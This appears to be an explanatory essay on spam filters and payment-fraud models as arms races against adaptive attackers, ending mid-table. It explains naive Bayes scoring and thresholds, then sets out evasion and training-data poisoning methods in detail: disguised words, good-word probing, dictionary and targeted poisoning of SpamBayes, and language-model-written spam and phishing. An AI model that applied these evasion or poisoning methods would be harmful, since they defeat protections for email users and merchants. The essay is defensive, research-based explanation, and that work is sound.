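# Spam filtering and payment fraud detection as arms races against adaptive adversaries

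## What spam filters and fraud models do, and the question they raise

A spam filter is a program that estimates how likely an email is to be junk. A payment-fraud model estimates how likely it is that someone other than the rightful customer is making a purchase. Email providers, banks and online shops have run such programs since the 1990s.

Spam filters and fraud models are scoped classifiers, which means they sort items into categories for a single bounded job. They score each message or payment for how likely it is to be spam or fraud. The job is difficult because, unlike a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs, these classifiers face people who are trying to fool them. Spammers and fraudsters earn money only when the score is wrong, so they find out what the defences catch and then do something different.

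### Spam, and where the filter sits

Cormack's survey *Email Spam Filtering* (2008) defines spam as unwanted communication sent indiscriminately and intended to be delivered despite measures to stop it. The definition therefore includes evasion and, in effect, volume. Sending email costs so little that a campaign can profit if one recipient in ten thousand responds, or even fewer, and a spammer can offset a filter that stops nine messages in ten by sending ten times as many.

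A spam filter checks incoming mail before it reaches the inbox, either on the provider's server or on the user's own machine. It usually checks one message at a time, using the text, the sender's details, its record of earlier messages, and often outside sources such as lists of known spamming computers. Messages that pass go to the inbox, and the rest go to a quarantine folder, which most people rarely or never open. Users can report spam they find in the inbox or good messages they find in quarantine. Each report becomes a label, a record of what the message really was, which engineers can use to improve the filter.

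Spam labels are imperfect because people disagree about what is spam. Cormack cites a study in which Hotmail users misjudged about 3 per cent of a random sample of their own mail, and a researcher who carefully reviewed the same 1,900 messages twice reached different verdicts on three.

### The path of a card payment

In the UK in 2023, people made 29.1 billion card payments worth £985 billion, 61 per cent of all payments by number, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2025). The regulator's earlier *Market review into the supply of card-acquiring services* (2021) describes the route each payment takes.

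Suppose a customer buys an £80 pair of shoes from an online shop (the merchant). Software on the shop's website captures the card details and sends them to the acquirer, which is the bank or other firm that processes the shop's card payments. The acquirer forwards them to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, and the network passes them to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer checks that the customer has enough money and that nobody has reported the card lost or stolen. Its approval or refusal travels back along the same route. The shop generally receives the money one or several days after the sale.

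Merchants and card issuers can score for fraud at several points on this route. The merchant can score the order. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), writing from the travel site Booking.com, describe how such a system works in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*. It combines the model's score with rules written by investigators, then lets the order through, asks the customer for further proof of identity, blocks the order or sends it to an investigator. The issuer can also score the payment when deciding whether to approve it. A slower check may follow once the payment has gone through. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a more elaborate model that looks at the card's past transactions and raises alerts, after which investigators block the card if they confirm fraud. Investigators can look at only so many cases, so the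 system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day.

Now suppose the buyer was a thief with stolen card details and every check missed it. This is card-not-present fraud, the use of stolen details online, by phone or by post, without the physical card. The shop ships the shoes. Later, the real cardholder notices the payment and disputes it with the issuer. If the network's rules support the complaint, the issuer raises a chargeback, which claims the money back from the acquirer, and the acquirer tries to recover it from the shop.

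The shop also learns about fraud through chargebacks. Merchants often label charged-back payments as fraud and train their models on them, but *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) notes that chargebacks can take several weeks or months to arrive. The time between a payment and reliable knowledge of whether it was fraudulent is called the label delay. The labels can also be wrong, because customers dispute payments for goods that never came as well as fraudulent ones. And a payment that the system blocks can never produce a chargeback, so the shop cannot confirm its suspicion. Tax and colleagues describe a common remedy: approving a certain percentage of payments whatever their score. The company then learns the outcomes of some payments it would otherwise have blocked, but it knowingly lets some fraud through.

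### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

To act on a score, the operator has to choose a threshold, above which the system blocks or flags an item. Any threshold will put some items on the wrong side. A false positive is a legitimate message or payment that the system blocks or flags, and a false negative is a spam message or fraudulent payment that it lets through. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both at once requires a model that better separates legitimate items from spam or fraud.

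The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Let p be the probability that an item is bad, L the harm from losing a good item, and M the harm from missing a bad one. Blocking does less expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × L, or equivalently, when p is greater than L / (L + M).

For email, L is usually much larger than M. A spam message in the inbox usually causes a moment's irritation, while a lost message might be the one from a spouse that says to come home right away. Viruses and messages that steal passwords can do far more harm. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a paper that presented spam as a research problem for data mining, Fawcett assumes for one calculation that a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative. The formula gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91. One early filter that Fawcett cites used 0.999, which treats one lost message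 as 999 times as bad as one spam message in the inbox. Fawcett also reports a practical reason for caution from Ken Schneider, the chief technology officer of a filtering company. Schneider's view is that losing even a little good mail defeats the purpose of a filter, because users go back to searching the spam folder.

The threshold is different for payments. If the £80 shoes cost the shop £60, it loses £60 of stock when it misses a fraud and £20 of profit when it refuses an honest customer. The threshold is therefore 20/80, so the shop should refuse any order with more than a one-in-four chance of being fraudulent. This leaves out fees and the chance that an honest customer who is refused never comes back. A merchant with thinner profit margins should set the threshold even lower.

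The rarity of fraud makes this harder. Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineering account by a payments company, puts it at about one payment in every thousand. Good payments outnumber bad ones so heavily that even a tiny error rate among them produces a pile of false alarms. Stripe also gave card issuers rough figures for its tools, on a Stripe documentation page that the company has since marked as deprecated:

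| What the issuer gives priority to | Share of flagged charges that are fraud | Share of all fraud caught | Share of payment volume affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing fraud | 10–15% | 25–30% | 0.06–0.07% |
| A balance of the two | 15–20% | 20–25% | 0.02–0.04% |
| Approving payments | 25–30% | 10–15% | 0.01–0.02% |

Even with the most lenient setting, at least seven in ten flagged charges are genuine. The stricter settings catch about twice as much fraud but are wrong more often about the payments they flag. These figures are for one company's product, but the trade-off is general. A low fraud figure is therefore of little use without the number of false positives, since refusing every payment would also stop all fraud.

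### Drift and retraining

A classifier that works well today may work badly next year, even if nobody changes the program, because spam, fraud or legitimate activity has come to look different. Engineers call this change concept drift. In April 2003, for example, sellers advertised "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards mainly through a flood of spam. For a few weeks the words in those advertisements were excellent evidence of spam, but after the campaign faded, Fawcett found that few of the terms peculiar to it kept much predictive power. Legitimate behaviour drifts as well. Tax and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which changed what honest customers did and so made ordinary purchases unlike those in the models' training data.

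Adversarial drift is the part of concept drift that opponents cause by changing tactics to avoid detection, unlike drift caused by events such as a pandemic. When filters began to look for "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra", which a person can read but a simple word search misses. Fraudsters also adapt, shifting from attacks that fail to ones that get through. According to Tax and colleagues, they occasionally retry old attacks to see whether the system still catches them. Successful detection brings on adversarial drift, since spammers have no reason to change tactics if a filter catches nothing.

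The standard response is retraining, which means fitting the model again on newer labelled examples. Suppose investigators at an online shop notice a run of fraudulent orders that the model scores as safe. They write a rule to block orders that fit the pattern, and they label the cases they have confirmed. Engineers then retrain the model with those cases included, and once it detects the attack, the shop can drop the rule. Tax and colleagues say that e-commerce companies have the computing power to retrain every day, but the constraint is often how quickly labels arrive. A model retrained every night on chargebacks is still learning from fraud that is weeks old, which is one reason the investigators' quicker verdicts are so useful.

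### The question

The history of spam filtering and fraud detection bears on a dispute about advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI services can supply what people would otherwise want from goal-directed agents. An AI service performs a bounded task on request and has no open-ended goals, whereas a goal-directed agent chooses its own actions over time to bring about an outcome. Drexler argues that even military and economic competition do not in themselves require agents, and he lists "disarming an opponent" among the things services might do. One objection is that adaptive opponents are an exception. On this view, a service built for a fixed task will fail once somebody is working to change the task, and keeping up would take a system that watches the opponent, anticipates the next move and acts on its own initiative. Spam filters and fraud models are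 bounded services that have faced adaptive opponents for decades, and there are data on their performance. Have they kept up with these opponents, and did that require anything like an agent?

Cormack called the spam filters of 2008 remarkably effective, but in the same survey repeated the common belief that filtering methods become obsolete as quickly as people invent them. Both claims could be true if people keep inventing new methods.

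Nobody expects spam or fraud to disappear, so holding ground here means parity, a state in which the harm that gets through, relative to traffic or spending, does not rise over the years, at a cost the defender can bear. Under parity, the total harm and the cost of defence can both still grow. Suppose card spending doubles over ten years while fraud stays at 5 basis points (5 hundredths of one per cent, or 5p per £100 spent). The rate of harm is stable, but the amount has doubled, and if the average theft is the same size, so has the number of thefts. If banks also now spend three times as much on investigators, computing and security checks, the cost of defence has grown faster than the card spending it protects.

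By this definition, these banks have kept parity, as long as they can afford their defences. The fraud rate is the fairest measure of the contest, because when customers spend twice as much, thieves have roughly twice the opportunities. A government that wants to know whether fraud has become a smaller problem should look at the total amount lost instead. The cost of defence matters most for how long parity can last, because a defence that needs a larger share of revenue every year will eventually become unaffordable, even if the fraud rate stays steady. Security budgets also leave out the burden on honest customers whose payments the bank refuses and on people whose mail goes missing.

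## How a spam filter scores a message and how spammers get past it

The standard spam filter of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word of a message as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies them together. The calculation is short enough to do by hand, and each of the main tricks spammers have used is easiest to understand as an attack on one part of it.

### The arithmetic of a score

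Suppose 80 per cent of the mail that reaches an address is spam. Before anyone looks at a particular message, the odds that it is spam are 4 to 1. These are the prior odds. Bayes' theorem, a standard result in probability, gives the odds after looking at the words:

odds of spam given the words = prior odds × P(words | spam) / P(words | legitimate)

Here P(words | spam) is the probability that a spam message contains these words, and P(words | legitimate) is the same probability for legitimate mail. The probability of spam given the words is P(spam) × P(words | spam) / P(words). Dividing this by the corresponding expression for legitimate mail cancels P(words) and gives the formula.

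The fraction on the right is called a likelihood ratio. Nobody can measure it directly for a whole message, because almost every message is a combination of words that has never occurred before. The filter therefore makes the naive assumption that words occur independently of one another within spam and within legitimate mail. The ratio then becomes a product of one ratio per word, each of which a program can estimate by counting. If "refinance" appears in 2 per cent of spam and 0.2 per cent of legitimate mail, its ratio is 10.

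The assumption is false, since words such as "click" and "here" tend to appear together and the filter counts much the same evidence twice. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, were among the first to use the method on spam. They doubted that its scores were accurate probabilities, but the scores still separated junk from legitimate mail well. They trained a filter on 1,538 messages, tested it on 251 later ones, and blocked only those that scored above 99.9 per cent. Using words alone, the filter caught 94.3 per cent of the junk, and 97.1 per cent of what it blocked was junk. After they added about 35 typical phrases and 20 features unrelated to wording, such as the sender's type of domain and the hour of arrival, it caught 98.3 per cent of the junk and blocked no legitimate mail. In a test this small, however, a single message changes the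 figures noticeably.

The method became popular after the programmer Paul Graham published *A Plan for Spam* (2002). His filter scored each message using only the fifteen words that gave the strongest evidence, and counted each appearance of a word in legitimate mail twice to protect against false positives. He trained it on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones of his own. It missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, and he reported no false positives. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), his follow-up, traces the idea to two papers given at one conference in 1998.

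Suppose a filter has prior odds of 4 to 1 and a threshold of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. A message arrives with two spammy words, "refinance" with a ratio of 10 and "guaranteed" with a ratio of 5. The odds become 4 × 10 × 5, or 200 to 1. This is a probability of 200/201, about 0.995, so the filter blocks the message.

The spammer sends it again with three innocent words at the bottom. Each appears in 20 per cent of legitimate mail and 5 per cent of spam, so each has a ratio of 1/4. The odds fall to 200 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or about 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.76, and the filter delivers the message. One innocent word would have been enough, because it lowers the odds to 50 to 1, which is already below the threshold.

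Users report the padded spam and engineers retrain the filter on it. If the three padding words now appear in 20 per cent of spam too, their ratios rise to 1. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the odds return to 200 to 1 and the filter blocks the message again. The retrained filter also quarantines some legitimate email. A real mortgage broker's message containing the same five words used to score 0.76 and now scores 0.995.

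Programmers usually work with the logarithms of the ratios, which turns the multiplication into addition. Each word then has a fixed weight, positive if it is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and the filter compares the total with a threshold. Spammers exploit the fact that a word's weight does not depend on what else the message contains. They can leave the advertisement as it is and lower the total by changing the rest of the message.

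### Disguised words

The crudest method is to disguise incriminating words so that the filter doesn't recognize them. A filter has no ratio for "refin@nce" until examples appear in its training data. Graham gave unknown words a spam probability of 0.4, a ratio of 2/3, so disguising both words in the example cuts the odds from 200 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. Besides punctuated words such as "v.ia.g.ra", Fawcett found spam with invented formatting tags or hidden comments inside words, so that the recipient saw "click here" while a program reading the raw text found only fragments.

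A disguised word that spammers reuse soon works against them, because legitimate senders do not write it that way. Graham's filter began to score a word after about five appearances, and it assigned a spam probability of 0.99 to any word it had found only in spam. That is a ratio of 99, so the disguised word counts much more heavily against a message than the plain word, which has a ratio of 10.

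The spammer therefore needs a steady supply of new spellings. A six-letter word has five gaps between its letters. If the spammer can leave each gap empty or put one of ten punctuation marks in it, there are 161,050 ways to disguise the word. No filter could collect enough examples of each. Fawcett found a better method in use, which was to strip out embedded punctuation and bogus tags before counting, and to treat their presence as further evidence of spam.

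### Innocent words

Padding a message with innocent words leaves the sales pitch readable and adds evidence that the message is legitimate. Graham saw this effect when an advertisement for a firm called Hostex reached his inbox because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and "morris". In his own mail, the first two words were associated with programming and the third was a friend's name, but in most people's mail all three would have been neutral. One of his reasons for wanting every user to have a personal filter was that a spammer cannot tune one message to many users' different vocabularies.

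Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested a single filter for everyone, the arrangement that suits spammers better. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail volunteers and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first eight days of May 2004. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also gives each word a weight but chooses the weights jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They set both filters to block 10 per cent of legitimate mail, a high figure that partly reflects users' labelling mistakes. Then they worked out how many extra words would get half of the blocked spam through.

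| How the spammer chooses the words | Words needed against naive Bayes | Words needed against maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest words in ordinary English | 898 | 845 |
| Words much commoner in ordinary English than in spam | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by sending test messages | 59 (3,083 tests) | 20 (4,262 tests) |
| Best good words found by sending test messages | 29 (61,982 tests) | 9 (68,987 tests) |

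The first two rows show the result for whichever of four collections of English text helped the spammer most. Adding random dictionary words, the easiest choice, made a message look more like spam. By 2004 so much spam contained random words that such a word was more likely to indicate spam than legitimate mail.

The methods in the last two rows require an account behind the filter, so that the spammer can see which messages arrive. The spammer starts with one message that the filter delivers and one that it blocks, then changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it, which leaves a message just past the threshold for blocking. The spammer then adds dictionary words to this message one by one, and any word that gets it delivered is a good word. Several thousand tests are reasonable for someone about to send 10 million messages, but Lowd and Meek thought 10,000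 tests might be too many for a filter that guards only 1,000 accounts.

Before the attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent fewer spam messages than naive Bayes, but it was much easier to beat once the spammer could test messages against it. It had put large negative weights on many more words, and the spammer could find those words by testing.

Padding had cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63 per cent with the first good words and 87 per cent with the best, and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by more than 99 per cent. To test retraining, Lowd and Meek padded the spam in a further set of 5,000 messages and added those messages to the training data with extra weight. Both filters then blocked as much spam as they had before any attack, to within about 1.5 per cent. Retraining therefore worked well against a word list already in use, but the experiment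 did not let the spammer probe the retrained filter for new words, so it does not show which side would win if both kept adapting. Retraining works as long as it is faster than the spammer's search, which Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" it is.

They also considered detecting the padding itself, since a list of unrelated words is easy to spot. They rejected the idea because a spammer could find real paragraphs that contained the right words, or generate some with a language model.

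### Text inside images

In 2005 spammers began to put the whole advertisement into a picture. A filter that reads only text finds no spammy words in such a message, so the odds in the worked example stay at the prior 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. The filter then delivers the message unless something else, such as the sender's address, identifies it as spam. Attaching a file may even have helped spam get through, because in 1998 Sahami and colleagues had counted an attached document as a sign of legitimate mail, since most junk had none.

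*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, reports that spammers sent large amounts of image spam in 2006 and 2007. Filter makers responded with digital fingerprints of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. To defeat both, spammers added random noise to their images, which made them look much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. Researchers then trained classifiers on the visual properties of the images. Image spam later declined, but the paper does not establish how much any one of these measures contributed.

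### Corrupting the training data

Retraining defeats padding, but it also lets an attacker change the filter by sending it email to learn from. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed how to do this to SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker sends messages full of words common in legitimate mail, hoping the filter will label them as spam. After retraining, the filter treats those words as evidence of spam and starts to block legitimate mail. Users who keep losing good messages turn the filter off, which lets all the spam through.

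The researchers trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages that each contained a dictionary of about 90,000 words or more. The attack messages made up only about 1 per cent of the training mail, but they damaged the filter so much that most users would have been better off without it.

So few messages are enough because they can greatly change the ratio for a rare word. Suppose an innocent word appears in 20 of the 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of the 5,000 spam messages, a spam-to-legitimate ratio of 1/4. After the attack adds 101 spam messages containing the word, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its ratio rises to about 5. For a common word that appears in 1,000 legitimate messages and 250 spam messages, the same attack raises the ratio only from 1/4 to about 1/3. But much of the vocabulary that distinguishes real correspondence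 is rare, so the attack weakens the filter's best evidence.

The figure of 1 per cent makes the attack look somewhat more impressive than it was, because the attack messages were enormous. When they made up 2 per cent of the training mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original messages combined. A limit on length would have caught them. Nelson and colleagues thought that attackers could adapt to such a limit, but did not investigate this.

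A second attack requires less spam but more knowledge of the target message. For example, a contractor could send a customer spam containing the names of a rival, its products and its staff, so that the filter, once retrained, blocks the rival's bid. With 300 attack messages in a mailbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30 per cent of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified it 60 per cent of the time.

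Nelson and colleagues proposed two defences. One tests each new message before training on it and discards it if it makes the filter markedly worse. The other resets the thresholds from the data, so they rise if poisoning pushes every score up. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reports that the first defence stops the dictionary messages completely and the second reduces the damage, but the targeted attack remains difficult to stop because the attacker knows more.

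Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports two earlier, smaller tests in which poisoning with common words cut the share of blocked messages that were really spam, from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in the other. The researchers suggested a simpler remedy, which was to assign a neutral ratio of 1 to any word that an attacker could easily guess. The filter then loses some useful evidence, but what remains is harder to fake.

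### Filter and spammer as players in a game

All these defences were devised after somebody had thought of the attack. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to account for the spammer's best response in advance, when designing the filter. They treated filtering as a game in which each side acts to maximise its own gain.

In this game, the spammer can alter a message but loses points for every change. In the simplest version, the spammer loses 1 point for each added word and gains 20 for a delivered spam, so adding more than about 20 words is not worthwhile. The best strategy is to bring the spam score under the threshold while losing as few points as possible. When adding words, the spammer starts with the most innocent one and works down the list. If getting past the filter would lose more points than delivery gains, the spammer sends the message unchanged.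 The filter gains 1 point for each correct decision and loses 1 for each missed spam. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message it blocks, depending on the version.

The filter's move is to work backwards. Given a message x′, it considers every spam message x that the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

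With one innocent word added, the message in the worked example has odds of 50 to 1, well below the threshold, so an ordinary naive Bayes filter delivers it. But a spammer would produce this same message by altering one that scored 200 to 1. The new filter counts the probability of that original, so it may block the altered message.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the penalty for a false positive set at 10, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add words, it missed all 481, while the new filter missed 93. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

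False positives also fell, from two to none in the test with added words. A skilled spammer always disguises a mildly suspicious message before sending it, so one with no disguise is probably legitimate.

These results depend on assumptions that would not hold for real spammers. They assume that each side knows everything about the other, including every word's weight and the penalty for every change, and that the spammer makes the best possible changes but believes the filter is still the ordinary kind. They also assume that the original training data is clean, though Nelson and colleagues later showed that an attacker could contaminate it. Lowd and Meek called the assumptions about the attacker unrealistic and doubted that the method would work against opponents who know less but keep trying.

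When the spammer kept adding words and the filter kept retraining, the game never settled. The spammer added the words that the filter scored as most innocent, those words became common in spam, and retraining took away their value, so the spammer switched to others. Once the first set had disappeared from spam, the next retraining made the filter score it as innocent again, and the spammer went back to it. The filter's performance swung between two levels for as long as the game lasted. A filter that kept older spam in its training data would presumably penalize the old words for longer, but it would also adapt more slowly to anything new. Dalvi and colleagues thought that people would always have to step in regularly.

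### Modern filters and AI-written spam

Many newer filters use neural networks, which can take account of the order and context of words and so do not need the naive assumption. To test whether this makes them harder to fool, Hotoğlu and colleagues trained six neural filters on several collections of real mail and attacked them. Without an attack, all six correctly classified between 97 and 99 per cent of messages from the energy company Enron.

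When the researchers replaced the words that mattered most with a token the filters did not recognise, the accuracy of two filters fell to 55 per cent, and that of the other four fell to between 76 and 89 per cent. Inserting random letters into those words reduced the accuracy of all six to between 64 and 85 per cent. Replacing words with synonyms left every filter at 94 per cent or better. The most effective attacks were mostly the ones that spoiled the message. In one example, inserted letters turn "localhost" into "loscahblhost", and an advertisement written that way would be much less effective. The attackers could also look up the spam score of any word, which spammers can rarely do, and the filters did not change during the tests.

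A language model lets spammers get around this trade-off. It can reword a message completely while keeping it readable, and it can put innocent words into sensible sentences, much as Lowd and Meek had feared. Hotoğlu and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed, to write 500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones, then ran them through the six filters trained on Enron mail. Five of the filters classified between 32 and 46 per cent of the messages correctly. The sixth, built on a small pre-trained language model called DistilBERT, classified 71 per cent correctly.

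The filters probably did badly because they were trained on one company's mail from around 2000 and couldn't reliably classify a chatbot's prose, whether legitimate or spam, rather than because AI-written spam is especially good at evading filters. A filter that delivered all 1,000 messages would have got 500 right. The worst of the six got 322 right, so it must have misjudged at least 178 of the legitimate ones. The spam was also unsubtle: one message offered half off everything plus a free phone, and another offered a free holiday in the Maldives. This mismatch between training data and newer mail is called concept drift, and retraining on recent mail is the obvious thing to try.

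A second experiment suggests the opposite. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a detector for phishing, email that poses as a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. Its developers trained it only on older phishing and harmless mail, then tested it on 333 AI-written messages tailored to their targets. It scored 91 per cent on a measure that combines the share of flagged messages that were phishing with the share of phishing it caught. So a model can recognise AI-written phishing without training on any, at least in a small sample of messages that nobody has adjusted to beat that detector.

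Filters that depend on fixed keywords are more vulnerable. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites studies in which they did much worse after a language model reworded the message. Defenders can also use language models. The same paper tested two large ones, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, and both were good at spotting phishing without special training. They had more trouble telling ordinary spam from wanted mail, a distinction people also disagree on. It is less clear how well such detectors work when spammers try to fool them, a question that *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) calls understudied.

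To show that AI text evades filters better in practice, a study would have to follow a working filter over the years in which spammers adopted language models, and none of these experiments did. Counting how much spam AI now writes would not settle the question either if the sample came from mail that filters had already caught. The evidence so far supports the claim that AI text gets past keyword rules and outdated models, but there is no good evidence yet that it gets past filters whose owners keep them current.

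There is stronger evidence that AI-written phishing reads well. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* cites work in which people clicked on it about as often as on human-written phishing. It is also cheap to produce. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism* mentions a study that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write more than 600 personalised phishing emails aimed at British Members of Parliament, for less than a cent each.

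In 2002 Graham predicted that filters would reduce spam to a bland line and a link, and that so few people would respond that many spammers would give up. A language model can write a message that is bland enough to pass a filter but still persuades the person who opens it. Spammers may therefore gain more from extra replies to the messages that get through than from getting more messages through.

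## How spam filters are kept up to date, and how fast old ones fail

To keep a spam filter current, engineers repeatedly collect recent mail, get people to label it, retrain the filter, check that it does not block too much legitimate mail, release it, and watch what spammers do next. The history of Microsoft's Hotmail service shows how each step works and where it can go wrong.

### The update loop at Hotmail

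Microsoft trained its first filters on mail that twenty users had labelled by hand from their own inboxes, then ran them for many months without an update. This worked well enough while spam changed little and words such as "sex", "free" and "money" remained reliable signs of it. As filters spread, spammers learned which words to avoid and which innocent ones to add, so Microsoft needed much more labelled mail and needed it much more often.

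The system got its labels from its users, as Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite explain in *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale*. Every day, it picked one random message from the mail of each of more than 100,000 volunteers and asked the volunteer whether the message was good or spam. Between April and June 2003, this produced over two million labelled messages.

Relying on complaints instead would have given Microsoft a skewed sample of spam. Hulten and colleagues had the impression that people were more likely to report spam the more it offended them, so training data drawn from complaints would probably contain too much pornography and too few mortgage offers. Complaints also supply no examples of good mail, which a filter needs as well.

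How often a filter is retrained also matters. A spam campaign usually lasted about a week, according to *How long does a spam run last, anyways?* (2006), a Microsoft blog post by one of the company's anti-spam staff. One from September 2004, with the subject line "Dan Rather must be fired!", lasted nine days. A filter retrained once a month will often be trained on campaigns that are already over, which helps only if later ones reuse the same words or tricks.

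By 2007 Microsoft could train a new filter from scratch on more than a million messages in about an hour, so computing time was not the main limit on how often filters could be updated. It had also replaced naive Bayes with methods that set all the word weights jointly, which could halve the amount of spam that got through.

Fresh spam is easy to collect from spam traps, which are addresses that no real person uses, but fresh legitimate mail is private and so harder to get. *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* (Martins da Cruz and Cormack, 2009) tested the effect of updating only the spam. It used one person's mailbox and combined the latest month of spam with legitimate mail that was at least a month older. The filter caught almost all the spam but blocked far more legitimate mail than before, because it had learned to tell new messages from old ones. It was using clues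 such as server names, software versions and daylight saving time, most of them in the technical header that records a message's route. Deleting the whole header made the filter's overall error about ten times as large, but deleting only the clues to a message's age largely fixed the problem.

Before releasing a retrained filter, engineers test it on labelled mail that was not used to train it and set the threshold. Microsoft set its thresholds so that its filter acted only on mail it rated as almost certainly spam. Tests on old mail don't measure how spammers will adapt to a new filter, because they sent that mail before encountering it. Some of Microsoft's techniques worked well on a broad range of past Hotmail messages, but spammers adapted to them within a week of release.

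How long a filter update stays effective depends on how many alternatives the spammer has. In 2003, about 5 per cent of Hotmail spam replaced ordinary letters with numerical codes that the recipient's email program turned back into letters. Legitimate senders rarely do this, so the trick was easy to detect. Spammers gave it up soon after Microsoft and others began looking for it, and by 2004 its share was zero. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke up words with hidden comments or other formatting tags rose from 7 to 15 per cent. There are many ways to do that, and some are difficult to detect.

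Spammers were also putting more work into each message. Notes published by Apache (2004), the organisation behind the free filter SpamAssassin, summarise Hulten's talk on two samples of Hotmail spam collected about a year apart. The average number of evasion tricks per message rose from 1.33 to 1.73. One trick, adding links to respectable websites, was absent from the first sample and appeared in 10 per cent of the second.

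A provider as large as Hotmail is an attractive target for spammers. They can open accounts there for the kind of testing that Lowd and Meek studied, and keep checking them during a campaign to see whether they need to change the message. But the provider's size also lets it combine information from hundreds of millions of users and notice a new attack quickly.

Software did the repetitive work in this loop of picking the messages, prompting the volunteers and recalculating the weights. Engineers decided what the software should count as evidence. Retraining adjusts the weights, but an engineer has to program a filter to decode disguised letters before it counts words.

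Gmail's engineers made a similar change in 2023, when they replaced the part of the spam classifier that turns text into numbers. Retraining on new labels could not have done this by itself. The new component, RETVec, handles misspellings and look-alike characters better, so the classifier depends less on having each disguise in its training data. Google reported that the change improved spam detection by 38 per cent and reduced false positives by 19 per cent.

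### Six generations of SpamAssassin

The Hotmail figures follow a few tricks for about a year. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, a 2010 study by Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, covers a much longer period. They ran each of six SpamAssassin releases, dated from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages that spam traps had collected between 1998 and 2010, so they could see how a 2003 filter would have handled the spam of 2008, and the reverse.

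SpamAssassin relies heavily on rules that people write. A rule might look for a misspelling of "Viagra" or an impossible date, and each rule that matches adds points to the message's score. The filter treats a message as spam when its score reaches 5, the usual threshold. The developers replaced rules quickly. The June 2004 release dropped 315 of the previous release's 591 rules and added 187. Version 3.2.0, released in January 2007, added 367.

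For every release except the last, which was too recent to judge, the new rules matched less and less spam after the release date. The researchers also worked out which of the six rule sets had the most matching rules for each message. Release 3.2.0 had the most for more than 65 per cent of the spam from 2006, the year before it came out, but for less than 30 per cent of the spam from 2007. Developers had written each release's rules for spam they had already seen, and most releases did best by this measure on spam from the year before they appeared.

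The fall from 65 to 30 per cent shows only that another rule set matched more rules, not that the filter stopped working within a year. A message can trigger six rules in one release and eight in another, and both releases may still block it. The detection results are more informative. Calais Guerra and colleagues sorted the spam into four groups according to which releases recognised it. The bottom row of the table combines the groups, weighted by size.

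| Group of spam | Share of archive | 2002 release | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Classical" spam | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Commonest kind from about 2004 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Kind that grew from 2007 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Kind found mostly before 2002 | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
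| All groups together | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

The 2007 release still recognised nearly all of the two largest groups of spam, but it failed completely on the kind that grew after it came out. Earlier releases did much worse. The second group became the most common kind of spam around 2004, but the 2005 release caught only about a fifth of it, and users had to wait for the 2007 release to catch the rest. The researchers concluded that developers concentrate on a kind of spam once it makes up about a tenth of the total.

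New rule sets also miss some old spam that earlier ones caught. The 2004 release would have caught slightly less of the whole archive than the 2003 release, and the 2009 release caught none of the oldest group, while the 2007 release had caught a third of it. Dropping those rules was reasonable while that kind of spam was rare, but the researchers saw signs that it was becoming more common again.

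They also measured how common each trick was before and after SpamAssassin began to look for it. These are some of the largest changes:

| Feature of the spam | Release that began detecting it | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Outlook message number | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
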